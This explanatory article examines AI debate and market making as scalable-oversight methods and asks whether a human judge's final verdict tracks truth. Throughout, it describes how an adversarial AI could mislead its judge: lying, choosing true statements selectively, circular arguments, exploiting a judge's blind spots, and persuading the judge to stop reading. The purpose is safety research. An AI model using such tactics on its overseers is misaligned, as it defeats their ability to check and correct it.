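# Whether a human judge's final verdict tracks truth under superhuman adversarial argument

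## Debate, market making and the human judge

Debate and market making are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Both belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can keep giving AI systems accurate feedback as those systems surpass them. In each method, AI models produce arguments about a question and a human judge weighs them. The judge's conclusion at the end of the exchange, called the final verdict, determines how training changes the models.

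Debate and market making are meant to address a weakness in ordinary training with human feedback. In that training, people mark which of a model's outputs they prefer, and the model is trained to make that kind of output more likely. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how far this condition holds. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person can't demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result easily enough. On still harder questions, even a fully explained answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a rater can only reward what looks right.

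Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gave the example of asking a model for candidate drug molecules against a new disease. The model might do this better than any human, but its list is of little use if nobody has reason to trust it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expected the same difficulty to arise in many kinds of work if AI systems match or exceed human abilities. As a remedy, they examined having another superhuman system point out the flaws in a system's output.

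### Debate

A person who cannot find a flaw may still be able to follow someone else who points to it. The alleged flaw may itself be spurious, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and its critic a chance to answer the reply. Irving and colleagues turned this into a game:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
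4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts the debaters to win more often.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. After the opening answers, the judge would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. The objection would switch the judge to Alaska, and the reply would switch the judge back to Bali. Ideally, the exchange continues until one debater sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Actual debates have a length limit, so their verdicts only approximate the belief the judge would hold once no further argument would change it.

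The reward in step 5 depends on the verdict and not directly on the truth. The judge's instructions can mention truth, and Irving and colleagues suggested the wording "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." But a debater that wins with a false answer gets the same reward as one that wins with a correct answer. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, learned from a similar contest, but the rules of Go decided the winner, and no sequence of moves could change how those rules scored the board. A human judge might be persuaded to give the wrong verdict. The case for expecting honest debaters anyway rests on a separate claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

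In the 2018 version of the debate protocol, the debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one. After training, a user needs only the opening answer and can skip the debate. Bowman described a version in which the researchers assign each debater one of two opposing answers and the judge reports a degree of confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. The judge may stay at 50% when neither side has made a complete case, even if one side argued much better. Bowman's team accepted that many questions would stay unresolved, provided the judge was right on the ones that were resolved.

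### Market making

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a relative of debate in which the two models have different jobs. In the scheme that Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, set out, a predictor forecasts what the judge will conclude and an adversary tries to upset the forecast. For a yes-or-no question the procedure runs as follows:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will end at "yes".
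2. The adversary sees that number and writes the argument that will move the predictor's next number furthest, in either direction.
3. The argument joins the question, and the predictor reads both and states a new probability.
4. The loop repeats until the predictions stop changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability of "yes", which becomes the standard for scoring the predictor.

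After training, the developer keeps the predictor as a question-answering system and throws the adversary away.

The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events and a contract's price serves as a probability. A trader who can influence the event can profit by buying at the current price and then moving the probability. If the price still holds steady, it must already reflect everything the trader could do. In Hubinger's proposal, the event is "the judge will say yes", and the trader influences the judge with arguments. A stable price is then an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing all the trader's possible arguments.

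Write pₜ for the predictor's probability after t arguments and q for the judge's final probability. The two training objectives are:

Predictor's loss at step t = −q log pₜ − (1 − q) log(1 − pₜ)

Adversary's reward at step t = |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's formula is the log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. It is lowest when pₜ equals q, and it becomes very large when the predictor is nearly certain of something the judge does not conclude. The adversary's formula is the size of the next shift in the prediction, which Hubinger wrote with a minus sign, as a loss to minimise. No prediction follows the last argument, so q can be used instead.

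In an invented example, the question is whether a bridge design will carry its rated load, and the predictor starts at 0.50. The adversary cites a successful load test, and the prediction rises to 0.80. The adversary would now be rewarded most for arguing the other way, so it points out that the test used a different grade of steel, and the prediction falls to 0.65. Its next argument moves the prediction only to 0.66, and the loop stops. The judge reads everything and also settles on 0.66.

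| Arguments so far | Prediction | Adversary's reward for its next argument | Predictor's loss (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.694 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.641 |
| 3 | 0.66 | loop stops | 0.641 |

The predictor lost slightly more by jumping to 0.80 than it would have by staying at even odds. Over many questions, this trains it to discount an argument that a later argument will undo. If the bridge would in fact collapse, but the arguments and the judge were the same, every number in the table would stay the same, because neither formula has a term for the correct answer. The facts about the bridge can affect the numbers only through which arguments are available and how the judge responds to them.

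Hubinger stressed that the adversary must be myopic, meaning it tries to maximise only the next shift. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect more reward over the whole exchange. Paul Christiano had found the same fault in an older scheme by Katja Grace, which rewards a liar each time the liar's information changes the listener's mind.

However, rewarding immediate effect has its own drawback, because it can encourage an informant to leave out a correction. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), a listener thinks an event is 10% likely. A persuasive claim raises this to 40%, but the claim and a correction together raise it only to 20%. If the informant's payment is the immediate gain in the listener's log score, the claim alone earns log 4, twice the log 2 earned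 by the full story. In Hubinger's units, the shifts are 0.30 and 0.10, so the adversary has the same incentive to omit the correction. Market making adds a next turn, in which the adversary can earn a further shift of 0.20 by giving the correction and moving the prediction down from 0.40. This remedy works only if the judge accepts the correction.

The loop also may not always settle. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, a commenter imagined a judge who has to estimate the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary reveals a 20 and a 30, claims to have drawn them at random, and suggests a total of 2,500. In fact, it picked two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. If some argument of this kind exists against every answer, including the right one, no prediction is stable. Hubinger replied that a further argument should exist to undo the trick, and that the adversary would then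 have no lasting incentive to use it. The commenter doubted that such rebuttals would always fit within an exchange of limited length, and the two did not resolve the point.

Hubinger tentatively expected market making to do at least as well as debate, because the adversary may argue for any position, while a debate exposes the judge to only two. For open-ended questions, the predictor gives a probability distribution over all the answers the judge might write, and the adversary is rewarded according to how far the whole distribution moves.

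### Consultancy, answer keys and judge accuracy

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. The researchers assign the adviser an answer, right or wrong, and the adviser succeeds only if the judge picks it. If they assign the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half the time, no better than guessing between two answers. The adviser still has some reason to be forthcoming, as Bowman noted, since a judge who senses evasion may rule against it. Because the adviser has no opponent, the judge has to think of the objections alone, which takes work. In the experiment with human debaters that Bowman reported, debate transcripts were only 68% as long as consultancy transcripts.

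Judge accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the answer key, so measuring it requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. In the later stages of Bowman's experiment, judges reached about 84% accuracy on two-choice questions about stories they had not read. They confidently chose the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases, and were less sure when they made the other errors. The confident errors matter most for oversight because the judge gives no sign that anything is wrong, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many there are.

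The need for an answer key also makes the experiments differ from the intended use. Debate and market making are meant for questions that nobody can yet answer. To have a key, researchers use questions that somebody can answer and handicap the judge, most often by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". It makes accuracy measurable, but reading one extra story does not enable a debater to out-argue the judge on every subject.

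### AI models as stand-in judges

Many experiments have no human judge because training a debater takes many verdicts and human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues anticipated this and proposed that people would judge some debates, a model would learn to predict their verdicts, and the model would then judge most of the rest. Researchers could check the model by having people judge the same debates. Using a weaker AI model as the judge also lets experimenters set the gap in ability between judge and debaters, which they cannot do with people.

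How closely such a judge resembles a person depends on what it learned from. A model that learned from human verdicts should reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good sense. In the early AI experiments that Bowman described, the judge was a version of Anthropic's language model Claude 2, trained on the task with correct answers. Such training pushes a judge towards the correct answer, but it gives no reason to expect the judge to fall for or resist the same arguments that people do.

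The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, showed how specific a judge's weaknesses can be. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar revealed three pixels each, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The classifier's mistakes were fairly scattered with random pixels, but the liar's successes clustered on a few digits. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. A strong debater finds the weaknesses of its particular judge and rules, and a human judge's weaknesses may be completely different from the classifier's.

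*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) also tested market making without people, giving both roles to the same language model. The loop stopped when the last three predictions lay within 0.2 of one another, or after ten rounds. (The bridge example would have stopped at 0.66, since its last three predictions, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.66, span 0.15.) The paper compared the model's last judgement with its first across five sets of questions. Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average. GPT models gained between 1 and 3 points on four of the sets and lost a point on the fifth.

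The gains are real, but some of them may come simply from giving the model more time to reconsider. The difference from Hubinger's set-up that matters most here is that the model rated the claim itself and did not predict what a person would conclude about it. Gho and colleagues also assumed good faith on both sides and did not test deceptive arguments.

Replying to a question under the 2020 post, Hubinger conceded that some incorrect arguments might remain more convincing to a person than any correct one, even after the person had heard every possible counterargument. In that case, debate would reward the debater who used them, and the predictor in market making would score best by forecasting the person's mistaken conclusion.

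## What it means for a final verdict to track truth

The final verdict is what the judge concludes after a finite exchange, when the debate reaches its length limit or the market-making loop ends. One more argument might have changed it. The verdict may therefore be far from the endpoint, which is the belief the judge would hold once no further argument would change it.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a simple mathematical model in which a judge who updates correctly on every argument can still end up very far from the truth. Each argument in the model reveals one true fact. As an invented example, suppose a machine works only if all ten of its components are sound. All ten are, but the judge starts by giving each one even odds, and each debater may speak only five times. The honest debater reveals five sound components, while the opponent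 spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The other five components remain unknown, so the judge ends with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, that the machine works. Five more turns for the honest debater would have brought the judge to 100%. Kovařík and Carey proved that debate in their model leads the judge to the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. With even one turn too few, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

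### The endpoint and the correct answer

Hubinger designed market making to estimate the endpoint of a person's reflection. *AI safety via market making* describes this target as a sort of "reflective equilibrium", philosophers' term for the state a person reaches when reflection no longer gives them reason to revise their views. Hubinger thought market making should come closer to this state than debate, which covers only the two most convincing positions.

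The difference matters when a consideration weakens both debaters' cases. Suppose one debater blames a bridge failure on the steel and the other blames the concrete. Evidence of a faulty soil survey would make both explanations less likely. If it weakens them equally, neither debater gains by mentioning it, because each is rewarded for beating the other. In market making, the adversary would be rewarded for raising it, because it changes the judge's beliefs about the cause.

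How well this works depends on when training stops the loop. A commenter under Hubinger's post imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people have argued about for centuries without settling. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge thinks at that round, which on such a question might depend mostly on the judge's background and temperament. Hubinger answered that he meant the loop to run until the predictions converge, but he could not say what a trained predictor would do with a question that needed longer than any in its training. There may also be no endpoint to predict, as in the earlier example of the 100 numbers.

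Even a settled belief can be wrong. Ofer, another commenter, described an adversary whose first argument changes the judge's mind and persuades them to read nothing more. All later predictions are then identical and accurate. The procedure has found a belief that no longer changes, but only because the judge has stopped reading. A second commenter concluded more generally that "doesn't change their mind" may not coincide with "the answer is correct".

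Ofer's judge never hears the counterarguments, but Hubinger conceded more broadly that false arguments might win even after every rebuttal. He hoped cross-examination would help. Each argument would come with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, and the next adversary could question that copy or inspect its internal workings for signs of lying. This could expose statements the adversary knew to be false. It would help less with a misleading argument made entirely of true statements, or with a mistake the adversary shares with the judge.

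### Nozick's two conditions

Oversight needs a verdict that depends on which answer is correct. The philosopher Robert Nozick analysed this kind of dependence in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), as part of a theory of knowledge. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, give his two conditions for a person's belief in a claim:

- Variation: if the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
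- Adherence: if the claim were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. The judge in the earlier bridge example leaned towards "yes", and would have leaned the same way if the bridge were going to collapse but the arguments were unchanged. That judge fails the variation condition even if the bridge is sound, so a verdict can be correct by luck.

Nozick's wording runs into trouble with mathematics. A true theorem could not have been false, so there is no situation in which to ask what the judge would have believed if it were. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush concluded, as Becker and Black report, that the variation test does not apply to logical truths at all. A researcher can still take a large set of mathematical claims, some true and some false, and see how often the judge accepts each kind. This replaces a question about one claim with a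 pair of conditional probabilities. Roush restated Nozick's conditions in this form, with a threshold of 95%:

P(judge believes the claim | the claim is true) > 0.95

P(judge does not believe the claim | the claim is false) > 0.95

A judge can always meet the second condition by staying undecided, but will then fail the first.

Arló-Costa (2006), in a review of Roush's *Tracking Truth*, objected that conditional probabilities obey a different logic from Nozick's "if it were" statements, and that swapping one for the other is "a change of theme". Experiments on judges can hardly avoid the swap, because nobody can rerun a debate in a world where the answer is different. The drawback is that a judge who does well on a thousand questions about bridges may still have reached the right answer about one bridge for a bad reason.

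Critics of Nozick have concentrated on another feature of his theory, that you can track a claim without tracking what follows from it. You can track whether there is a desk in front of you, since you would notice if it were gone. If the desk is there, then you are not a brain in a vat being fed the illusion of a desk. But you don't track that, because if you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe you weren't. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the theory, but it is a practical problem for a judge. The judge may track whether a bridge passed its load test, because an ordinary failure would appear in the records, but might not track whether the records are a perfect forgery. Good results on ordinary test questions therefore do not show how the judge would do against a system that had gone to unusual lengths to deceive.

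### A judge who says "yes" too often

The two conditional probabilities also show why accuracy can be a poor measure of tracking. Imagine a judge who must answer "yes" or "no" after each debate. The judge ends at "yes" in 90% of cases where the claim is true and in 70% of cases where it is false. If nine claims in ten are true, the judge's accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

If only half the claims are true, it is

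0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The judge is the same in both calculations, but the first set of questions has more claims for which "yes" is the right answer. Someone who answered "yes" to everything without listening would do better on that set, with an accuracy of 90%.

A more useful measure is how much a verdict should change an observer's odds that the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from the imagined judge multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, whatever they were before. This is weak evidence, since a "yes" from a judge who met Roush's thresholds would multiply them by more than 19. A "no" from the imagined judge is stronger evidence than a "yes", because it divides the odds by three.

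| Share of claims that are true | Judge accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "yes" | Chance the claim is true after a "yes" | Chance the claim is true after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 56% | 25% |

The last two columns show what someone relying on the judge would want to know. They correspond roughly to safety, a rival to Nozick's variation condition. A belief is safe if the claim is true in all the close situations where the person believes it. Becker and Black describe an argument by John Greco that safety is the better test of a good informant. Unlike Nozick's conditions, though, the last two columns depend on how many claims were true to begin with, and nobody knows that number for the questions that most need oversight.

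### Stability, confidence, calibration and accuracy

A belief is stable if further argument would not move it, and confident if it is near 0 or 1. Calibration applies to a set of beliefs. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims they rate at 80% are true. A judge's beliefs can be stable, confident, calibrated and accurate without tracking truth. Suppose a judge knows that 90% of the claims in a set are true and answers "90%" to every one without listening to the arguments. The answers are stable, fairly confident, perfectly calibrated and on the right side 90% of the time, but they are the same for the true claims and the false ones.

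Confidence doesn't imply stability either. Kovařík and Carey constructed a debate in which the judge is sure of the answer after every turn but keeps reversing it. In a version with invented numbers, the judge must decide whether an odd number of eleven switches are on. Each switch had a 1% chance of being on, but all eleven are.

The judge starts out 90% confident that the number of switches that are on is even, since it is probably zero. The debater for "odd" reveals a switch that is on, and the judge becomes 91% confident in "odd". The debater for "even" reveals another, and the judge becomes 92% confident in "even". After five turns each, the judge is 99% confident in "even", but the one switch left is also on, so the number is odd. At every step the judge calculates correctly from the revealed switches, on the assumption that they were picked at random.

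If the debaters had spoken in the opposite order, "odd" would have won. Kovařík and Carey suggested that if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the result, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This test needs no answer key, but passing it proves little. In the example of the ten components, the judge ends at 3% whichever debater goes first, even though the machine works.

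A single accuracy figure can also hide how many judges the debate misled. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start with the right answer and 70 finish with it. The debate may have corrected ten judges and misled none, or it may have corrected 30 and misled 20. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore counts changes of mind in both directions and measures changes in confidence.

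### Average and worst cases

Kovařík and Carey define truth-promoting debate in two ways, both of which assume that the debaters play as well as possible. The error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one. A debate is truth-promoting to within ε in the worst case if the error is at most ε in every world the judge considers possible. It is truth-promoting to within ε in expectation if the average error, weighted by the probability of each world, is at most ε.

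The switch example shows how different these standards are. If no more than five switches are on, the honest debater can reveal all of them without help, and the judge ends at least 90% confident in the right answer. The chance that more than five are on is less than one in a billion. So the debate does very well on average, but in the worst case it leaves the judge almost certain of a falsehood.

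If the judge makes a systematic error, meaning a predictable mistake on a recognisable kind of question, training a debater to win rewards it for raising that kind of question. The judge's average accuracy on an experimenter's question set may then be a poor guide to accuracy on the questions debaters actually dispute, though it would be enough if those questions were chosen at random. A worst-case guarantee would cover the disputed questions, but nobody has one for a human judge.

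### Reporting a belief or scoring an argument

So far, a verdict has meant a statement of what the judge believes. In debate, it could also mean a statement of which side argued better. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked which of these a judge should report.

The natural instruction to a judge is to pick whichever answer now seems more likely to be true or, in market making, to give an honest probability. Demski thought this would train debaters badly, because an honest judge who catches a debater lying may still think the debater's answer is right, and the lie goes unpunished. Demski also worried about formats where one debater answers first. Once training has gone well, that debater will usually have taken the correct answer, so a judge who knows this may believe the first speaker whatever the second says. That removes the pressure meant to keep the first speaker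 honest.

School debates often treat a point as established if nobody refutes it, but this scoring rule favours whoever speaks last. Demski also considered a rule that the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses, but this rewards debaters for not explaining their answers. In his test case, the judge can add only two numbers at a time and has to decide the total of a long list. One debater says the total is 91, made up of 50 from the first half and 41 from the second. The other says 92 and refuses to explain. By explaining its answer, the first debater has given its opponent two more figures to attack.

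Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied that the judge should take into account how much of the debate is left. If a debater makes a claim and the opponent lets it pass, the judge should assume the claim could have survived a challenge lasting the remaining time. The debater who breaks the total into parts would then beat the one who refuses to explain. If the opponent challenges a part, the debate moves to that part. Under the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, the judge then decided the whole debate on the disputed part alone.

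If 91 wins under these rules, the opponent had a chance to attack the 50 and the 41 but did not succeed. The judge may have no other basis for assessing the total. Whether the verdict tracks the truth now depends on the debaters too, because an opponent has to find and challenge any wrong subtotal. Christiano called it an open research question how much a judge can infer when both answers look defensible in the time available. He expected the two kinds of verdict to agree in the end, because if debate works and the judge knows it does, the judge will believe the better-defended answer.

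Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, preferred that judges give their honest opinions. She suggested training debaters on human debates first, so that they would not have to learn everything from wins and losses. She also assumed that each debater would be assigned a side of a yes-or-no question, which gives the judge no reason to trust either one in advance. Demski agreed that this removed much of the difficulty. An honest opinion is also easier to test, since researchers can compare it directly with an answer key. If the verdict is about who argued better, they must also show that arguing better goes with being right.

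Some judges may do neither. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021) describes a hypothetical debate about 2 + 2 in which one debater says 4 and the other offers a convincing plan for reducing the risk of human extinction. A judge who cares about consequences might vote for the plan to train the system to produce more like it, and the vote would then not be evidence about the sum. A reader objected that the judge could mark 4 as correct and use the plan anyway. That seems right for a single debate, but the post's argument is about how the vote affects future training, so the judge would still be tempted to vote for the plan. Restricting debaters to a fixed list of answers would mostly remove that temptation, but the judge would have no correct answer to choose when every answer on the list is wrong.

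### Questions without an answer key

A verdict can track truth only if the question has a correct answer. Moral and philosophical questions have no answer key, and people disagree about whether some of them have correct answers at all. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones in these areas than in mathematics. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and it would be hard to test because researchers who cannot tell which arguments are sound cannot count the judge's mistakes.

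Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety and decision theory, described philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Judges in debate may face many such questions. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions judges actually face. Dai doubted this assumption in the online discussion of that work. A person asked something entirely new may give a confused answer or need far longer to think than the procedure allows.

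Dai's deeper worry was that philosophical opinion depends on the path people take to it. Once people accept a bad idea, it is hard to talk them out of it. He pointed to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and to the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers. Dai hoped that people left to themselves still make progress over time, by some process he did not claim to understand. But he thought this process was too fragile to withstand much "external optimization pressure", and a debater trained to change minds would apply that pressure.

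Another participant distinguished two kinds of hard question. Some have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. Nozick's conditions still make sense for these, even if nobody can check them, and the difficulty is the same as in a hard technical subject. Others, in this participant's view, have no true answer, and people have to decide what they want by weighing their intuitions against each other. The participant put ethics and decision theory in this group and considered them a separate problem from making debate work.

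If that view of ethics is right, there is nothing to find beyond what the judge would conclude after full reflection, so the endpoint might seem correct by definition. Dai's point about paths complicates this, because the same judge might settle on different moral views after hearing the same arguments in a different order. Each view would be an endpoint, and whoever chose the order would determine which one the judge reached.

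Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the original debate paper, broadly accepted Dai's concerns but was more hopeful about working around them. His group was looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate takes judges too far from the questions on which people are usually right. He compared this to physics before relativity, when physicists knew the speeds and sizes at which they had tested Newton's theory, and signs of its limits appeared long before anyone had a replacement. A judge might similarly be able to recognise that a question lies beyond the reach of current ideas, even if only the AI systems understood the better ones, and would then decline to answer.

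Dai had objected that nobody can say precisely where today's philosophical theories stop being reliable. He thought an AI system limited to Newtonian physics could be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries. Irving's approach gives up every answer that depends on the better theory. Irving accepted that this would be fatal to the approach if competition between AI systems made such answers necessary, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that they would not be needed.

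## The argument that truth is easier to defend

When a question does have a correct answer, Irving and colleagues expected the best debaters to be honest, because they thought it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. Step by step, their argument is roughly this:

1. A false answer contains a flaw, or rests on a claim that does.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The opponent can present it in a form the judge can check.
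4. The judge checks it and votes against the false answer.
5. A debater therefore does best by giving the true answer.

The claim that false answers contain flaws is nearly true by definition, although a flaw can exist without anyone being able to say where it is. Whether the opponent can find the flaw depends on the debaters. A liar much stronger than its opponent might make claims the opponent can't refute, so Irving and colleagues proposed using the same model for both sides. Putting the flaw into checkable form depends on both the debaters and the judge, since one debater has to simplify the dispute and the judge has to follow it. Whether the judge votes correctly after the check depends on the judge.

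The conclusion also depends on the assumption that true answers survive attack. If a dishonest opponent alleges a flaw in a true answer, the honest debater has to show the allegation is false, again in a form the judge can check.

To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues wanted a single flaw to decide the outcome. Unlike a speaker in a school debate, a debater could ignore everything its opponent said except one mistake. Judges may find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point that turns out to be misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Some good arguments consist of many weak pieces of evidence, each easy to attack. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters making such arguments state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it.

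Even if honesty is the best strategy, training might not settle on it. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so a debater that goes back to lying then wins.

### Settling a large question with one check

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may be able to assess a small piece of it. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a debate about how many prime numbers are in a very large range. In a smaller version, the question is how many primes are below 64. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check them all.

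Suppose the correct answer is 18 and one debater says 19. That debater must then say how many of the 19 are in each half of the range. The opponent picks the half whose count it thinks is wrong, the first debater splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on.

| Disputed range | True number of primes | Liar's number | Liar's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 18 | 19 | 11 + 8 |
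| 32–63 | 7 | 8 | 4 + 4 |
| 48–63 | 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 |
| 56–63 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 60–63 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 62–63 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 63 | 0 | 1 | none |

The liar can choose where to put the extra prime but can't remove it, because the counts for the two halves must add up to the count it has just defended. After six splits it has to claim that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that 63 is 7 × 9. If the debater had given the correct count of 18 and split it truthfully, its opponent would have had no wrong half to pick. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would take 20 splits, and the judge would still test only one number.

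The opponent has to challenge the part that is wrong, as in Demski's example of the two totals. If the opponent had disputed the range 0–31, where the liar's count was right, the lie would have survived. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can see who won and infer that the winner is probably the better player.

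They made the idea more general with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In place of the human judge, imagine a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If an adviser may give it a solution to check, it can also settle the problems in NP. A large sudoku is an example, since a completed grid is quick to check but may be very hard to find. Write q for the question, x for the adviser's statement and H for the judge program, which outputs 1 for "yes". The correct answer is "yes" if

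∃x: H(q, x) = 1

that is, if there is some statement that makes the judge say "yes". With two debaters taking turns, the condition becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … : H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

To win, the first debater needs an opening statement that leaves it with an answer to whatever the second replies, and so on, until the judge says "yes". If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains far harder problems than NP. PSPACE includes the problem of playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

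This result assumes a great deal about the judge and the debaters. The theorist chooses a suitable judge program for each problem. The program never makes a mistake, however many steps it checks, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called the comparison only an analogy. The first assumption already fails for a human judge, because nobody can design the person. In a debate about the primes below 128, a liar could put its extra prime at 91, which is 7 × 13 but looks prime to many people. A judge who made that mistake would rule for the liar even after doing every addition correctly.

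Many disputes also end in something much less familiar than a two-digit number. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says a particular lemma is the first mistake. The debate narrows until both sides accept three statements about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints" and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who has never met these terms might still see from the form of the sentences that it does. But Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this worrying. They didn't know whether people are good at checking sentences they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

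### Whether people can do the judge's job

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that only experiments on people could settle such questions. They described debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, debate could produce better verdicts than the judge would reach alone. But if the judge welcomes any statement that confirms the bias, debaters will learn to supply them, and the verdicts could be worse than the judge's own.

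This suggests a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it fails. Irving and Askell presented the threshold as an intuition. The range of abilities between clear failure and clear success could be very wide, or the threshold could be so high on some questions that even good judges fall short. They didn't know whether people are above or below it.

Adding judges has a similar effect. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong. With three independent judges, the majority is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% if each is right 40% of the time. The theorem also assumes that judges err independently, which is unlikely when they have all heard the same misleading argument.

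In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two debaters with expert knowledge argued about whether P is probably equal to BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly with the help of random choices. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, a failure that had little to do with bias. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions along the way. The first debate is a single case, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it shows that a debater can know the truth, argue for it and still not address what is confusing the judge.

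They proposed testing whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Testing the winning strategy matters because an honest debater who beats an unskilled liar might lose to a practised one. Some easy ways of catching human liars also might not work on AI systems. In an informal game they had tried, two people argued about whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. The judge could expose the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to invent details that fast, but a language model might not.

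### Misleading with true statements

In the prime-number debate, the liar eventually had to say something false. But a debater can also mislead by choosing which true things to say. In the earlier example of the 100 numbers, devised by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, a 20 and a 30 led the judge to expect far too high a total.

The adversary lied when it said it had drawn the two numbers at random, but it could leave out that claim and let the judge assume it. Each remaining statement would then pass any check, since the list does contain a 20 and a 30. The judge would have to notice that the adversary hadn't said how it chose the numbers.

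When Hubinger replied that a further argument would correct the judge, he had in mind something like splitting the prime count. That argument could cite the predictor's own totals for the two halves of the list, so the judge would only have to check that they add up. The totals for the halves would be supported by totals for the quarters, and so on down to single numbers.

Shah objected that if each argument can cover only two numbers, and the judge believes nothing they can't check, showing the whole list takes 50 arguments. Citing the predictor's totals is much shorter, but it requires the judge to trust figures they haven't checked, and wrong figures can support each other. In Shah's simple example, 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. If these sums were long calculations, the judge might accept each step without seeing that both results are wrong. Hubinger thought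 the judge could, at least in theory, insist on always moving to a simpler question. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice, because outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler. He thought debate would handle circular arguments better, because an opponent could point out the circle if the transcript was long enough to contain all of it.

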